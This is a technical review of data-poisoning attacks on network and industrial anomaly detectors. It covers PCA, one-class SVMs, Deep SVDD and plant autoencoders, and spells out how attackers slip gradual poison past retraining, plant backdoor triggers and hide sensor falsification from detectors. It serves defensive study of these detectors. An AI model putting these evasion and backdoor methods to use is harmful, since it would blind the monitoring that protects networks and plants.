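The false-alarm rates in this comparison are less certain because the Abilene traffic had no labels. The researchers fitted a smoothed curve to each flow and treated all but the 1% of points furthest from the curve as benign. They counted false alarms only in time slots where all flows were benign. If unusual points occurred independently across the 144 flows, only about 24% of the slots would qualify. The real share is probably higher because flows tend to surge together, but the method still excludes the slots where a detector is most likely to raise a false alarm.

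### Poisoning over several weeks

A sudden 10% or 20% rise in traffic might attract attention. The "boiling frog" attack, named after the folk tale about a frog in slowly heated water, starts with little chaff and adds more each week. Before each retraining, the detector discards the time slots it has flagged as anomalous. The chaff that remains shifts the subspace slightly, so the larger amount in the following week looks more normal.

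Abilene's traffic changed too much to test this properly. PCA often performed poorly from one week to the next even without an attacker. Rubinstein and colleagues instead generated artificial weeks from daily and weekly cycles fitted to week 20, with random noise and occasional harmless surges. They argue that such stable traffic is the easiest case for PCA, so an attack that succeeds there is strong evidence of a weakness. This is reasonable, but we can't infer from the results how long an attack would take on a real network.

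They describe each schedule by the weekly growth in average traffic on the poisoned links. The table also gives the compounded increase that this implies:

| Weekly growth | Weeks of poisoning | Extra traffic by the last week | Floods PCA missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 10 | 22% | more than 50% |
| 5% | 3 | 16% | 50% |
| 15% | 3 | 52% | more than 70% |

The result for 5% growth is the same in the 2008 abstract and the 2009 paper. Nelson contrasts the 18% jump needed to reach a 50% miss rate in a single week with "only a 5% average traffic increase" spread over three weeks. This comparison needs some care, because three successive rises of 5% compound to nearly 16% and the two attacks ran on different data. *Stealthy poisoning attacks on PCA-based anomaly detectors* describes the reduction in chaff as significant. For this schedule, the clearer advantage is that no single week looks much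 busier than the one before.

Discarding flagged data did little to stop the slow schedules. At growth rates of 1%, 2% and 5%, the detector rejected only about 5% of the chaff each week. At 15%, it rejected much more at first, but after about a month the poisoned model accepted nearly all the chaff.

A similar attack works on network coordinate systems, which give each computer a position on a virtual map so that others can estimate the delay to it without contacting it. In *The Frog-Boiling Attack*, Chan-Tin, Feldman and colleagues (2012) defeated filters for unusual position data and concluded that outlier detection alone cannot secure such systems.

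### Replacing variance with a robust measure

The defence, ANTIDOTE, keeps the idea of a normal subspace but chooses its directions differently. Instead of variance it uses the median absolute deviation (MAD), which is the median distance of the data from their own median:

MAD = median |zᵢ − median(z)|

For the values 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, the median is 3, the distances from it are 2, 1, 0, 1 and 2, and the MAD is 1. If someone changes the 5 to 100, the MAD is still 1, while the standard deviation rises from 1.6 to about 44. An adversary has to control half of the values to make the MAD as large as they like, and no measure of spread can require a larger share.

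PCA can compute its components directly with matrix algebra, but there is generally no efficient exact method for finding the direction with the largest MAD. ANTIDOTE therefore uses an approximate search called PCA-GRID, which Croux and colleagues published in 2007. The search centres the data on a multidimensional version of the median. It then starts with one candidate direction, tries a range of angles between it and each coordinate axis in turn, and keeps whichever gives the largest MAD. It repeats this over a narrower range of angles. After choosing a direction, it removes that direction from the data and looks for the next.

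ANTIDOTE also needs a different threshold. The residuals on Abilene had more extreme values than a normal distribution predicts, and with the new subspace the Q-statistic threshold was low enough to flag too much ordinary traffic. ANTIDOTE instead fits a Laplace distribution, which has heavier tails, to the squared residuals. It sets the distribution's centre from the median and its width from the MAD, so a few extreme training points cannot push the threshold up much either. The threshold is set so that a small chosen fraction β of the distribution lies above it.

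Nelson found that ANTIDOTE had a slightly lower AUROC than PCA on clean data. With 5% chaff it was already better, and the gap widened as the poisoning increased. At 10%, ANTIDOTE's balance of detections and false alarms remained close to ideal, and it outperformed PCA on most of the 144 flows. On the few where PCA did slightly better, both detectors worked very well.

ANTIDOTE missed roughly half as many floods as PCA at any given level of poisoning. For Add-More-If-Bigger chaff at 10%, that would mean missing about 14% of floods, still several times PCA's rate without poisoning.

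ANTIDOTE also slowed the boiling-frog attack. When the chaff grew by 1% or 2% a week, ANTIDOTE still missed fewer than 20% of floods after ten weeks, whereas PCA missed more than half at 2%. Under the faster schedules, ANTIDOTE's miss rate rose at first and then fell, because the chaff eventually became large enough for it to detect and discard. An attacker would therefore have to stop at the right moment, whereas each additional week helps against PCA.

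### The attacker who knows about ANTIDOTE

None of these tests included an adaptive attack, meaning one designed with knowledge of the defence. The globally informed attacker knew everything about the traffic, but the researchers optimised its chaff against PCA and then used the same kind of chaff against ANTIDOTE. This chaff was the most effective against PCA and the least effective against ANTIDOTE. That ordering probably reflects which detector the chaff was built for more than how well ANTIDOTE would withstand an adaptive attack.

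The results for random chaff suggest what an adaptive attacker might try. It worked about as well against ANTIDOTE as against PCA, although its effect on both was small. Nelson explains that it shifts roughly half of the measurements by a constant amount, which creates two clusters that are hard to distinguish with a subspace method. The MAD also stops being robust when half of the data is contaminated.

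The protection depends on the number of corrupted measurements, whereas the experiments quantify poisoning by the volume of added traffic. Each of the 2,016 measurements in a week covers all the links. Someone who controls a router can add a little chaff to every measurement, corrupting the whole training set along one flow while adding only a few percent to the traffic. The guarantee would not apply to such an attack. An attack optimised against the MAD itself would be needed to test whether modest changes to most of the measurements could turn ANTIDOTE's components far enough to hide a flood.

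In *Sensitivity of PCA for Traffic Anomaly Detection*, Ringberg, Soule and colleagues studied a week of traffic from Abilene and from Geant, another backbone, and found PCA difficult to tune even without an attacker. Routing failures could also contaminate its model of normal traffic. Brauckhoff, Salamatian and May later traced the sensitivity to PCA ignoring how measurements depend on earlier ones, and proposed a method that accounts for this. Nelson thought ANTIDOTE might also cope better with routing failures, but left that question, and whether the alternative method resists poisoning, for future work.

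## One-class support vector machines and support vector data description with poisoned training data

One-class support vector machines and SVDD model normal behaviour using only the few training records on or outside the boundary of the normal region, whereas centroid and PCA detectors use every record. Each of those few records therefore has far more influence than it would have in an average. The training problem limits that influence, and this limit gives a rough estimate of how many poisoned records an attacker needs.

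### Two ways to draw the boundary

SVDD, which David Tax and Robert Duin developed, looks for the centre a and radius R of a small sphere. If φ(x) is the position of input x in the kernel feature space, training on n records solves

minimise R² + (1/(νn)) Σ ξᵢ, subject to ‖φ(xᵢ) − a‖² ≤ R² + ξᵢ and ξᵢ ≥ 0

The slack ξᵢ is zero for a record inside the sphere and grows with squared distance for a record outside. The designer sets the penalty for leaving records out by choosing ν, between 0 and 1. Tax and Duin write this penalty as a single constant C.

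The one-class SVM, which Bernhard Schölkopf and colleagues described in 2001, finds its flat surface w·φ(x) = ρ by solving

minimise ½‖w‖² − ρ + (1/(νn)) Σ ξᵢ, subject to w·φ(xᵢ) ≥ ρ − ξᵢ and ξᵢ ≥ 0

The margin, which is the surface's distance from the origin, is ρ/‖w‖.

Both problems have an equivalent form, the dual, in which the unknowns are weights αᵢ, one for each training record. For the one-class SVM it is

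minimise ½ Σᵢⱼ αᵢαⱼK(xᵢ, xⱼ), subject to 0 ≤ αᵢ ≤ 1/(νn) and Σ αᵢ = 1

Here K(x, x′) = φ(x)·φ(x′) is the kernel, which measures how similar two records are. The solution w = Σ αᵢφ(xᵢ) is a weighted average of the training records. The SVDD centre is also a weighted average, with the same two constraints on the weights, but the SVDD dual has an extra term containing each record's similarity to itself, K(xᵢ, xᵢ). With the Gaussian kernel exp(−γ‖x − x′‖²), that similarity is always 1, so the extra term is constant and the two methods find the same weights and boundary.

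### How much one record can weigh

Records inside the boundary have a weight of zero. Those outside have the maximum weight, 1/(νn), and those exactly on the boundary can have any weight from zero to that maximum. Since the weights sum to 1, at most νn records can lie outside, and at least νn must have nonzero weight. So ν is an upper limit on the share of training records that the detector rejects and a lower limit on the share of "support vectors", the records that determine the boundary.

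With n = 1,000 and ν = 0.01, the ceiling on each record's weight is 0.1, so a single record can make up a tenth of the weighted average that defines the centre, compared with a thousandth in a plain average. If ten poisoned records lie far out on different sides of the normal data, the SVDD centre is the average of those ten, and the 990 genuine records contribute nothing to it. If a share p of the training data is poisoned, its combined weight is at most p/ν.

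How far this moves the centre depends on the kernel. In SVDD with a linear kernel, one record 1,000 units away gets the full weight of 0.1 and moves the centre about 100 units, whereas it would move a plain average by one unit. With a Gaussian kernel, no two records are more than √2 apart in feature space, so one record can move the centre at most 0.14 from the weighted average of the others.

That smaller movement can still be enough to hide a particular intrusion A. The one-class SVM accepts A if

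f(A) = Σ αᵢK(xᵢ, A) ≥ ρ

Suppose an attacker adds m copies of A to the training data, and A's kernel similarity to every normal record is practically zero. If the copies have a combined weight β, then f(A) = β, and no genuine record can score above 1 − β. If the copies were outside the boundary, each would have the maximum weight of 1/(νn), so β would be m/(νn). This is at least one half once m reaches νn/2. No genuine record then scores higher than A, so the boundary cannot exclude A and still include any of them. With ν = 0.01, five copies among 1,000 records are enough.

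The attacker needs even fewer copies if normal data are varied, because genuine records then score lower. If records on the boundary scored 0.2 before the attack, about two copies are enough. This calculation assumes that nobody screens the training pool, but an online centroid detector would reject the copies.

### What a larger ν costs

Raising ν lowers the ceiling but makes the detector reject more normal data. Schölkopf and colleagues showed that under mild conditions the rejected share of the training data approaches ν as the training set grows, and new normal inputs then set off alarms at about the same rate. The table's last column applies that rate to the 14,500 requests a day that Kloft and Laskov recorded on their web server.

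| ν (n = 1,000) | Largest weight of one record | Copies of an intrusion that are enough | Training records rejected, at most | False alarms per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.1 | 5 | 10 | 145 |
| 0.05 | 0.02 | 25 | 50 | 725 |
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 50 | 100 | 1,450 |

At ν = 1 every record has a weight of 1/n and the centre becomes the plain average. Few operators could tolerate the false alarms that would come from raising ν far towards 1. Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2014) point out in *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments* that harmless network traffic can also be unusual, so even accurate anomaly detectors often have high false-alarm rates.

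### Finding a poisoned record by its gradient

Copies of an intrusion are easy to find if someone checks the training data against known attacks. A more careful attacker would look for the record that does the most damage. *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* (Biggio, Nelson and Laskov, 2012) showed how to find such a record for a two-class SVM, which separates two labelled groups.

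Their attacker copies a record from one class, gives the copy the other class's label, and adds it to the training set. The attacker then measures the retrained SVM's hinge loss on a separate validation set. This loss grows as records fall further on the wrong side of the boundary. The attacker tries to move the poisoned record in the direction that increases the loss fastest. This is difficult because each move changes the training problem and therefore the boundary.

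The conditions that define the SVM's solution make the gradient of the loss easier to compute. Support vectors on the margin must satisfy exact equations, and these still hold after the poisoning point moves slightly, as long as no record switches between being inside the margin, on it and beyond it. Differentiating the equations gives a linear system. The attacker solves it to find how all the weights change with the move, and uses the result to compute the gradient. The attacker then moves the point a small step, retrains the SVM and repeats until the loss stops rising. The method also works for nonlinear kernels, and it produces an actual input rather than only a point in feature space.

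Biggio and colleagues tested the attack on pairs of handwritten digits from MNIST (7 against 1, 9 against 8, and 4 against 0), with 100 training images and a linear kernel. In the runs they show, one poisoned image raised the classification error from 2–5% to 15–20%. These results are close to a worst case, because the training set was small and the attacker knew all of it. They also varied widely between random samples.

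Much of the derivation carries over to one class. Margin support vectors of a one-class SVM satisfy Σⱼ αⱼK(xᵢ, xⱼ) = ρ, and the weights sum to 1. If a poisoned record p lies outside the boundary, its weight αₚ stays at the ceiling during a small move, and the response of the other weights satisfies

Kₛₛ dαₛ − dρ·1 = −αₚ dKₛₚ and Σ dαₛ = 0

where s stands for the margin support vectors. An attacker who wants A accepted would use this response to increase f(A) − ρ. The right-hand side is proportional to αₚ, so the ceiling of 1/(νn) also limits how much each move can achieve. A record well inside the normal region has a weight of zero and no effect at all.

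The two-class attack uses a false label to make the poisoned record contradict the genuine ones. This does not carry over to one-class training data, where the attacker can only present a record as normal. The error rates for digits are therefore a poor guide to how the method would affect an anomaly detector, and Biggio and colleagues did not test it on one.

### Disguised anomalies in the training data

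For an attack on a one-class SVM itself, the most detailed experiments are those of Weerasinghe, Erfani and colleagues (2019), in *Support vector machines resilient against training data integrity attacks*. Their attacker takes real anomalies and moves each one x towards the centre t of the normal data:

x′ = s·x + (1 − s)·t

A severity s of 1 leaves the anomaly unchanged, and a severity of 0 moves it to the centre. The attacker knows the distribution of normal data but does not optimise the points against the detector. In the experiments, 5% of the training records were disguised anomalies, with severities from 0.3 to 0.6. One data set used the digit 9 as normal data and the digit 8 as anomalies. The others used aeroplanes and trucks from CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, and the digits 8 and 0 from SVHN, a set of house-number photographs.

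When the test anomalies were disguised in the same way, training on poisoned rather than clean data lowered the detectors' F1 scores by at most 1%. Disguising anomalies at test time, known as evasion, was probably the larger problem.

This may be because the altered anomalies ended up so close to the average of the genuine images that they had little or no weight in training. Genuine images differ from one another and so lie some way from their average. An anomaly moved 40% to 70% of the way to that average may be closer to it than most genuine images are. An attacker trying to shift the boundary would do better to keep the poisoned records near or just beyond it. These results therefore don't show how well a one-class SVM would withstand optimised poison.

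The setting of ν may also have helped. In a further test, Weerasinghe and colleagues simulated radio transmitters, some of which belonged to rogue agents imitating civilian traffic. There ν was 0.13 and the rogue agents supplied 5% of the training data, so their combined weight could not exceed 0.05/0.13, or 38%. (The paper describes ν as a lower limit on the share of outliers, but its own dual makes it an upper limit.)

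### Random projection as a defence

Weerasinghe and colleagues propose hiding the feature space from the attacker. The defender multiplies the data by a random matrix, which reduces it to 20–80% of its original number of dimensions. A cosine function with random offsets then produces features whose inner products approximate the Gaussian kernel, and the defender trains a linear one-class SVM on these features. Erfani, Baktashmotlagh and colleagues had earlier used random projections in *R1SVM* to make one-class SVMs fast enough for large data sets.

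Some random projections mix normal records with anomalies, so the defender draws many projection matrices and keeps the one with the highest compactness. Compactness is the distance from the origin to the centre of the projected data, divided by the average distance of the records from that centre. Without labels, the defender has to compute it on poisoned data, so the attacker's records also influence the choice of matrix.

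When both the training data and the test anomalies were disguised, the defence cut false-negative rates by 7.25% on house numbers, 9.75% on CIFAR-10 and 24.87% on handwritten digits, compared with an ordinary one-class SVM. The abstract reports a maximum gain of 13.5% in detection rates, which is hard to reconcile with the 24.87% figure unless the two use different measures. Without an attack, the defended detector's F1 score was 2% lower on handwritten digits but 1% higher on CIFAR-10 and 8% higher on house numbers.

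In a comparison of several learners, the defended one-class SVM had the lowest false-negative rate under attack. Without an attack, a centroid detector using nearest-out missed fewer anomalies than the defended SVM on two of the three data sets, by 7.91% and 1.2%. A game-theoretic analysis then paired each attack severity with each number of dimensions the defender could choose. For handwritten digits, the defender's best choice was always 20% of the original dimensions. The attacker in this game can change only the severity, so the analysis does not cover an attacker who takes projections into account when designing the poison.

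The theoretical guarantee is weak. It concerns ‖w‖, because a shorter w means a wider margin for a given ρ. If r is the number of projected dimensions, w the solution on clean data and w′ the solution on poisoned data, the theorem states that

‖w‖ ≤ ‖w′‖ + 3√r/2

Every projected feature in the theorem is a cosine, so it lies between −1 and 1. The vector w is a weighted average of records with r such features each, so its length cannot exceed √r for any training data. The inequality is therefore always true and gives no information about the attack. *Unsupervised Adversarial Anomaly Detection using One-Class Support Vector Machines* (Weerasinghe, Erfani and colleagues, 2018) reported measured lengths of w of about 1,969 for r = 210 and 2,734 for r = 393. The theorem's constraints allow at most 14.5 and 19.8, so the software must have scaled the weights differently.

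The defence also depends on the attacker not knowing the projection. A fresh random matrix is easier to keep secret than a whole algorithm, but every good projection approximates the same Gaussian kernel, so poison that works against the exact kernel would probably work against many projections too. An attacker could check this by testing the poison on random projections. Weerasinghe and colleagues did not test this adaptive attack.

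### Deep SVDD and hidden triggers

Deep SVDD, which Lukas Ruff and colleagues introduced in 2018, replaces the fixed kernel with a neural network f that learns where to put each input. The network has parameters θ, and training pulls its outputs towards a centre c:

minimise (1/n) Σ ‖f(xᵢ) − c‖² + λ‖θ‖²

Each record makes up only 1/n of the sum, but it can also change the mapping f for every other input. The objective therefore has no equivalent of the 1/(νn) upper bound and does not limit the effect of a single poisoned record.

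Two attacks on this family of models plant a backdoor, a hidden flaw that affects the model only when an input contains a trigger. Both assume that the attacker trains the model for the victim, as a dishonest cloud provider might, and can change the training objective as well as the data. This attacker is much stronger than an outsider who contributes records.

In *Backdoor Attack against One-Class Sequential Anomaly Detection Models*, Cheng and Yuan (2024) attacked detectors of unusual log sequences from two supercomputers, BlueGene/L and Thunderbird. They took 50 normal sequences of 40 entries each and made 200 variants of each by filling six positions with other normal entries. These 10,000 variants made up a tenth of the training data and trained the network to ignore the six positions. Extra training terms kept the variants near the centre and close to their originals. The attacker could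 later put up to six abnormal entries in those positions.

On ordinary data, the backdoored Deep SVDD had an F1 of 95.2% on BlueGene/L and 95.6% on Thunderbird, compared with 93.9% and 95.5% for the clean model, so a customer's own validation tests would not reveal the backdoor. The backdoor matters most when an attack needs several abnormal entries. On Thunderbird, the clean model missed 99.9% of the attacker's sequences with one abnormal entry, but only 14.2% of those with six. Cheng and Yuan report that the backdoored models continued to miss most sequences as the number of abnormal entries rose.

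*BadSAD* (Cheng, Xu and Yuan, 2024) attacked DeepSAD, which extends Deep SVDD by also learning from a few labelled anomalies and pushing them away from the centre. The trigger was a white square in each corner of an image. The table gives the average share of anomalies with the trigger that each model accepted as normal. Fashion-MNIST is a collection of clothing images.

| Data set | Clean model | Trigger on normal training images | Trigger on anomalies labelled normal (BadNets) | Trigger on normal images, plus altered training (BadSAD) |
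|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0% | 4.3% | 84.8% | 97.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 26.6% | 54.6% | 71.0% | 86.7% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 2.3% | 18.5% | 80.1% | 92.9% |

The third column of results suggests that poisoned data alone can be sufficient, although Cheng and colleagues conclude the opposite from the second column. The third column covers BadNets, an older attack on image classifiers that leaves the training procedure unchanged and still gets most of the marked anomalies accepted. BadNets requires false labels, but an ordinary one-class detector treats everything in its training pool as normal, so any anomaly the attacker adds is already falsely labelled. This makes BadNets the more worrying result for operators who train their own detectors.

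The success rates for two further attacks in the comparison, Blended and WaNet, are identical in 29 of the 30 test settings, which is very unlikely for different triggers and suggests an error. Cheng and colleagues describe the share of images carrying the trigger only as "a small portion", so the results do not show how little poison would be enough. BadSAD is easier to notice on CIFAR-10, where it lowered the AUROC on ordinary images from 77.4% to 67.5%, than on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, where the drops were 1.4 and 3.1 percentage points.

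### Robust variants and data cleaning

Mennatallah Amer, Markus Goldstein and Slim Abdennadher proposed two robust variants of the one-class SVM in 2013. One fixes each record's slack in advance, in proportion to the record's distance from the mean of the data, so a remote outlier hardly affects the boundary. But fixing the slack also replaces the dual's ceiling of 1/(νn) on each record's weight with a penalty on weight that grows with the record's distance from the mean. A poisoned record close to the normal data incurs little penalty, so it could end up with more weight than in the ordinary one-class SVM.

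The other variant estimates which records are normal and ignores the rest, but it must keep a minimum share of the records. This minimum does not limit the effect of a poisoned record that the variant keeps. The evaluation of both variants used standard data sets with ordinary outliers, so it gives little evidence about a directed attack.

A robust method that always finds the best boundary would probably be too slow. Ding, Yang and Huang (2020), in *Defending SVMs Against Poisoning Attacks*, prove that training a one-class SVM with planted outliers is NP-complete even in its simplest form, without slack. No known algorithm solves such problems efficiently in every case. Ding and colleagues also examine cleaning the data first with DBSCAN, a clustering method that removes records with too few close neighbours. This should catch isolated poison, but identical copies of an intrusion are each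 other's neighbours, so they survive if there are enough of them to form a cluster.

Any filter that learns from the poisoned data can also be attacked. Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017) showed this in *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, using two-class SVMs on the digits 1 and 7. They could guarantee a test error of at most 7% if the filter used the true centre of each class, but their attack raised the error to 40% when the filter estimated the centres from data that included 30% poison.

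A softer form of cleaning keeps suspicious records but gives them less weight. *Defending Distributed Classifiers Against Data Poisoning Attacks* (Weerasinghe, Alpcan and colleagues, 2020) does this using a measure of how far each record stands out from its neighbours, and reports a 10% average reduction in classification errors. The method is for two-class SVMs, but a one-class version could cap the weight of each suspicious record below 1/(νn).

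## Poisoning an autoencoder that is retrained on plant data

An autoencoder trained on a plant's records can become useless as the plant changes. Giulio Zizzo and colleagues saw this when they compared records from one testbed at two different times, and solved it by retraining on the newer data. But retraining also lets anyone who can falsify a sensor's readings put false data into the training set, and so train the detector to accept a later attack on the plant.

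Three papers study this kind of poisoning, and their conclusions differ. In *Can't Boil This Frog*, Kravchik and Shabtai (2020) concluded that plant autoencoders resist poisoning better than malware detectors and image classifiers do. In *Poisoning Attacks on Cyber Attack Detectors for Industrial Control Systems*, Kravchik, Biggio and Shabtai (2021) then hid seven of the ten attacks from the 2020 paper, some of them with a single poisoned sample. In *Practical Evaluation of Poisoning Attacks on Online Anomaly Detectors*, Kravchik, Demetrio and colleagues (2022) extended the work to a simulated chemical plant whose controllers react to the false readings.

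### An attacker who controls a sensor

Sensors in a plant send their readings to a programmable logic controller, a small computer that operates the pumps and valves. The controller passes the readings to the control room, where the detector runs. In all three papers, the attacker can replace or reprogram a sensor at a remote site, or falsify its signal on the cable, but cannot get into the protected network between the controller and the control room. The controller and the detector therefore receive the same false values.

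Suppose an attacker reports a low water level for a full tank. The controller keeps filling the tank until it overflows. An unpoisoned detector would raise an alarm because the reported level does not fit the other signals, so the attacker has to change what the detector classifies as normal before sending the false reading.

The detector retrains only on data that raised no alarm, so the attacker has to proceed gradually, as in the boiling-frog attack on PCA. The attacker knows the network, its settings and the retraining schedule. If the schedule is secret, the attacker can space injections further apart than any plausible retraining period.

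When an outsider poisons a web server's detector, genuine requests in the training data limit the effect. An attacker who controls a sensor supplies all of its new readings, so only the older training data and the other sensors' readings limit how far the model shifts.

### The alarm rule and the attacker's problem

The autoencoder reads a window of consecutive time steps from several signals at once. With four signals and 20 steps, for example, it compresses and rebuilds 80 numbers. If x̂ₖ is the rebuilt version of the readings xₖ at step k, the detector takes the error of the worst sensor, ‖x̂ₖ − xₖ‖∞, and finds the smallest such error over the last K steps:

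g = minₖ ‖x̂ₖ − xₖ‖∞

The detector raises an alarm if g exceeds the threshold τ. With a threshold of 0.2, errors of 0.5, 0.4, 0.19 and 0.6 in one window raise no alarm, because 0.19 is below the threshold. This rule prevents false alarms from brief spikes, but it also helps the attacker, who only has to bring the error under the threshold once in every window.

The attacker starts with a planned attack Xₐ and looks for a set of poisoned samples P that solves

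minimise L(Xₐ, w\*), where w\* minimises J(D ∪ P, w), subject to g(P) ≤ τ and g(V) ≤ τ

Here D is the existing training data, V is a set of normal validation data, w stands for the network's weights, J is the training loss and L is the squared reconstruction error on the attack. The attacker chooses poison so that the retrained model reconstructs the attack well, while neither the poison nor normal data sets off an alarm. This is a two-level problem, because the attacker has to retrain the model to find out how well any candidate poison works.

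Each poisoned sample has to be a long stretch of signal because the autoencoder's windows overlap, so one changed reading appears in many windows and has to look plausible in each. For periodic signals, a sample covers at least one full period.

### Two ways to find the poison

The interpolation algorithm requires the attacker to know both the normal signal and the planned attack. It first tries a sample halfway between the two. If the sample sets off an alarm, the algorithm takes a shorter step. Otherwise it adds the sample to the poison, retrains the model and continues from there with a longer step. It stops when the planned attack no longer sets off an alarm in the retrained model or the steps become negligible.

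Suppose a reading is normally 0, the attack needs it to be 0.8, and the threshold is 0.2. Suppose also that after each retraining the model rebuilds the last accepted sample perfectly. If every alarm halves the step, the algorithm adds samples at 0.2, 0.35, 0.46 and 0.63. The attack is then 0.17 away from what the model rebuilds, so it raises no alarm. A real model moves less in each round, because the old training data pull it back towards 0.

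The other algorithm, back-gradient optimisation, calculates how to change the poison. The error on the attack depends on a poisoned sample x only through the trained weights, so its gradient is

∇ₓL = (∂w\*/∂x)ᵀ ∇_w L

The term ∂w\*/∂x describes how the trained weights respond to a small change in the poison. For a support vector machine, an attacker can get it from the equations that define the solution. An autoencoder has too many weights for this, and its training usually stops before it satisfies such equations exactly. The algorithm instead runs training backwards, an approach that Luis Muñoz-González and colleagues first used for poisoning in 2017. Ordinary training subtracts a multiple α of the gradient at each step, so adding it back approximately recovers the earlier weights:

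wₜ₋₁ ≈ wₜ + α∇_w J(x, wₜ)

While stepping back, the algorithm keeps two running derivatives, one for the weights (dw) and one for the poison (dx). It starts with dw = ∇_w L(Xₐ, w) and dx = 0, and at each step updates

dx ← dx − α·dw·∇ₓ∇_w J and dw ← dw − α·dw·∇_w∇_w J

At the end, dx is an estimate of how the poison affects the error on the attack. The attacker moves the poison a little in the direction that reduces this error, then repeats. When a move would set off an alarm, the algorithm adds the last version of the poison that would not set one off to the training set and takes smaller steps.

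Either method can overshoot and make the model raise alarms on normal data. The algorithm then adds clean data until the alarms stop. An attacker could presumably add clean data by letting the sensor report true values for a while.

Interpolation is faster than back-gradient optimisation. In Kravchik and Shabtai's tests, one iteration took about 1.2 seconds, compared with 33 to 67 seconds. The gap narrowed in the later papers, which used different hardware and longer signals, to 28–47 seconds for interpolation and 53–84 for back-gradient optimisation. With their limit of 300 iterations, a search would take at most about four hours with interpolation and seven with back-gradient optimisation.

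The plant's retraining schedule is probably a tighter limit on the attack. The experiments retrain the model after every poisoned sample, so an attack that needs 39 samples needs about 39 rounds of retraining, which would take nine months if the plant retrained weekly.

### Results on synthetic signals

All three papers first test the algorithms on artificial waves with random noise. The attacker falsifies one signal by raising it either at its lowest point, where the false value stays within the normal range, or at its highest point, where the false value exceeds that range.

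In 2020, Kravchik and Shabtai found that the autoencoder was hard to poison. With the short overlapping windows that plant detectors normally use, neither algorithm could hide any significant attack at the top of the wave. When the model took a whole signal as input, interpolation could hide deviations of up to 0.4, but only with more poisoned data than there was training data.

The later experiments were more favourable to the attacker. The table shows the largest deviation each algorithm hid for each window length, with the number of poisoned samples in brackets.

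| Algorithm and place on the wave | 2 steps | 12 steps | 22 steps | 32 steps | 42 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Back-gradient, lowest point | 0.60 (52) | 0.90 (26) | 0.90 (12) | 0.90 (68) | 0.90 (85) |
| Interpolation, lowest point | 0.80 (6) | 0.50 (106) | 0.60 (98) | 0.40 (89) | none |
| Back-gradient, highest point | 0.30 (6) | 0.40 (14) | 0.40 (123) | 0.40 (67) | 0.35 (45) |
| Interpolation, highest point | 0.50 (10) | 0.30 (5) | 0.30 (2) | 0.30 (106) | none |

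A deviation of 0.9 at the lowest point takes the reading almost to the top of its normal range. Part of the improvement over 2020 may come from a change of scale. The earlier waves ran from −1 to 1 and the later ones from −0.5 to 0.5, but the threshold stayed at 0.2, so the later detector tolerated errors of 20% of the normal range instead of 10%.

The amounts of poison were still large. Each sample lasted two periods of the wave and the original training set had 20 periods, so 85 samples amount to more than eight times the original training data. The results also varied. In separate runs with a window of 22 steps, back-gradient optimisation hid a deviation of 0.4 but failed for every deviation tested from 0.5 to 0.9.

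### Why the results on the water plant changed

The SWaT records contain attacks in which someone falsified a sensor, usually a tank's level gauge. Kravchik and Shabtai selected ten and could not hide any at full size. They then clipped the attacks to smaller sizes and hid four. One of the four needed no poison because its error was already below the threshold of 0.2. Lowering the threshold to 0.1 stopped that attack, and adding two related sensors to the model stopped the other three.

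In 2021, Kravchik and colleagues hid seven of these ten attacks without clipping them. The table gives the number of poisoned samples for each window length, first for interpolation and then for back-gradient optimisation. A dash means the algorithm found no solution.

| SWaT attack | Falsified gauge | 2 steps | 10 steps | 20 steps | 30 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 (threshold 0.1) | Tank 1, slow rise | 1 / 1 | 2 / 1 | 4 / 11 | 8 / 9 |
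| 7 | Tank 3, jump up | 1 / 1 | 1 / 9 | 6 / 21 | 15 / 11 |
| 16 (threshold 0.1) | Tank 3, slow fall | 3 / 1 | – / – | – / – | – / – |
| 31 (threshold 0.1) | Tank 4, drop | 11 / – | 31 / – | 29 / – | 39 / – |
| 32 | Tank 3, jump up | 1 / 1 | 3 / 2 | 5 / 5 | 5 / 10 |
| 33 | Tank 1, jump up | 2 / 1 | 3 / 6 | 11 / 9 | 19 / – |
| 36 | Tank 1, drop | 1 / 1 | 2 / 4 | 35 / 8 | 32 / 9 |

Interpolation succeeded in 25 of the 28 settings and back-gradient optimisation in 20, so the more sophisticated method had no clear advantage here. Kravchik and colleagues suggest that the small steps of back-gradient optimisation suit closely related signals, such as the synthetic waves, while interpolation's larger steps work better for real sensors that are more loosely connected.

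Neither of the later papers explains the reversal, but their methods suggest some reasons. The most important is probably the change in attack data. In 2020, the researchers used the readings recorded during the attacks, which often lay far outside the normal range. In attack 32, for example, the false level reached 1.81 on a scale where the highest normal value was 1. Because the recordings do not show the true level, the later papers recreated each attack by altering a stretch of normal data, with deviations no larger than the width of the normal range. They also left out the three attacks on sensors other than level gauges, one of which had by far the largest deviation.

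Recreating the attacks also removed the plant's reaction. In the original recordings, pumps and flows respond to the false level, so several signals look unusual together. In the recreated attacks, only the falsified signal changes and the others look normal. This may be why adding sensors stopped poisoning in the 2020 experiments but not in the later ones. For attacks 33 and 36, both sets of experiments used the same four signals and a threshold of 0.2. The earlier attempts failed even after clipping, while the later ones needed only one or two samples with the shortest window.

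The network and the retraining procedure changed as well. No experiment varied these factors one at a time, so we can't tell how much each contributed. The 2020 conclusion that neural networks for physical systems are inherently hard to poison was too broad, since it rested on one set of attacks and one detector. But the later attacks succeeded on an easier version of the problem. Kravchik and colleagues still see "a certain inherent robustness" in these detectors, because many attacks need so much poison.

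The default threshold in the poisoning tests also favoured the attacker. It was 0.2, but on SWaT the detector could use a threshold as low as 0.05 without false alarms.

Kravchik and colleagues added two more water data sets in 2022. BATADAL comes from a simulated distribution network and WADI from a physical testbed. Interpolation hid the BATADAL attacks with one to eight poisoning samples and the WADI attack with one to three. It failed on WADI when the window was 30 steps long, but back-gradient optimisation succeeded in that case with 32 samples.

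### Poison made for a different detector

An attacker may not know every detail of the detector. In an experiment on synthetic signals, Kravchik and colleagues tested how much this matters by training one model with poison made for another.

Changing the training method offered little protection. The researchers made the poison for a detector trained with plain gradient descent, then tried it on detectors trained with two common variants, Momentum and Adam. They report that 13 of 32 successful attacks (40%) also worked with Momentum and nine (28%) with Adam. But their results table lists only 16 successful attacks, with the same 13 and nine transfers, which would make the rates 81% and 56%.

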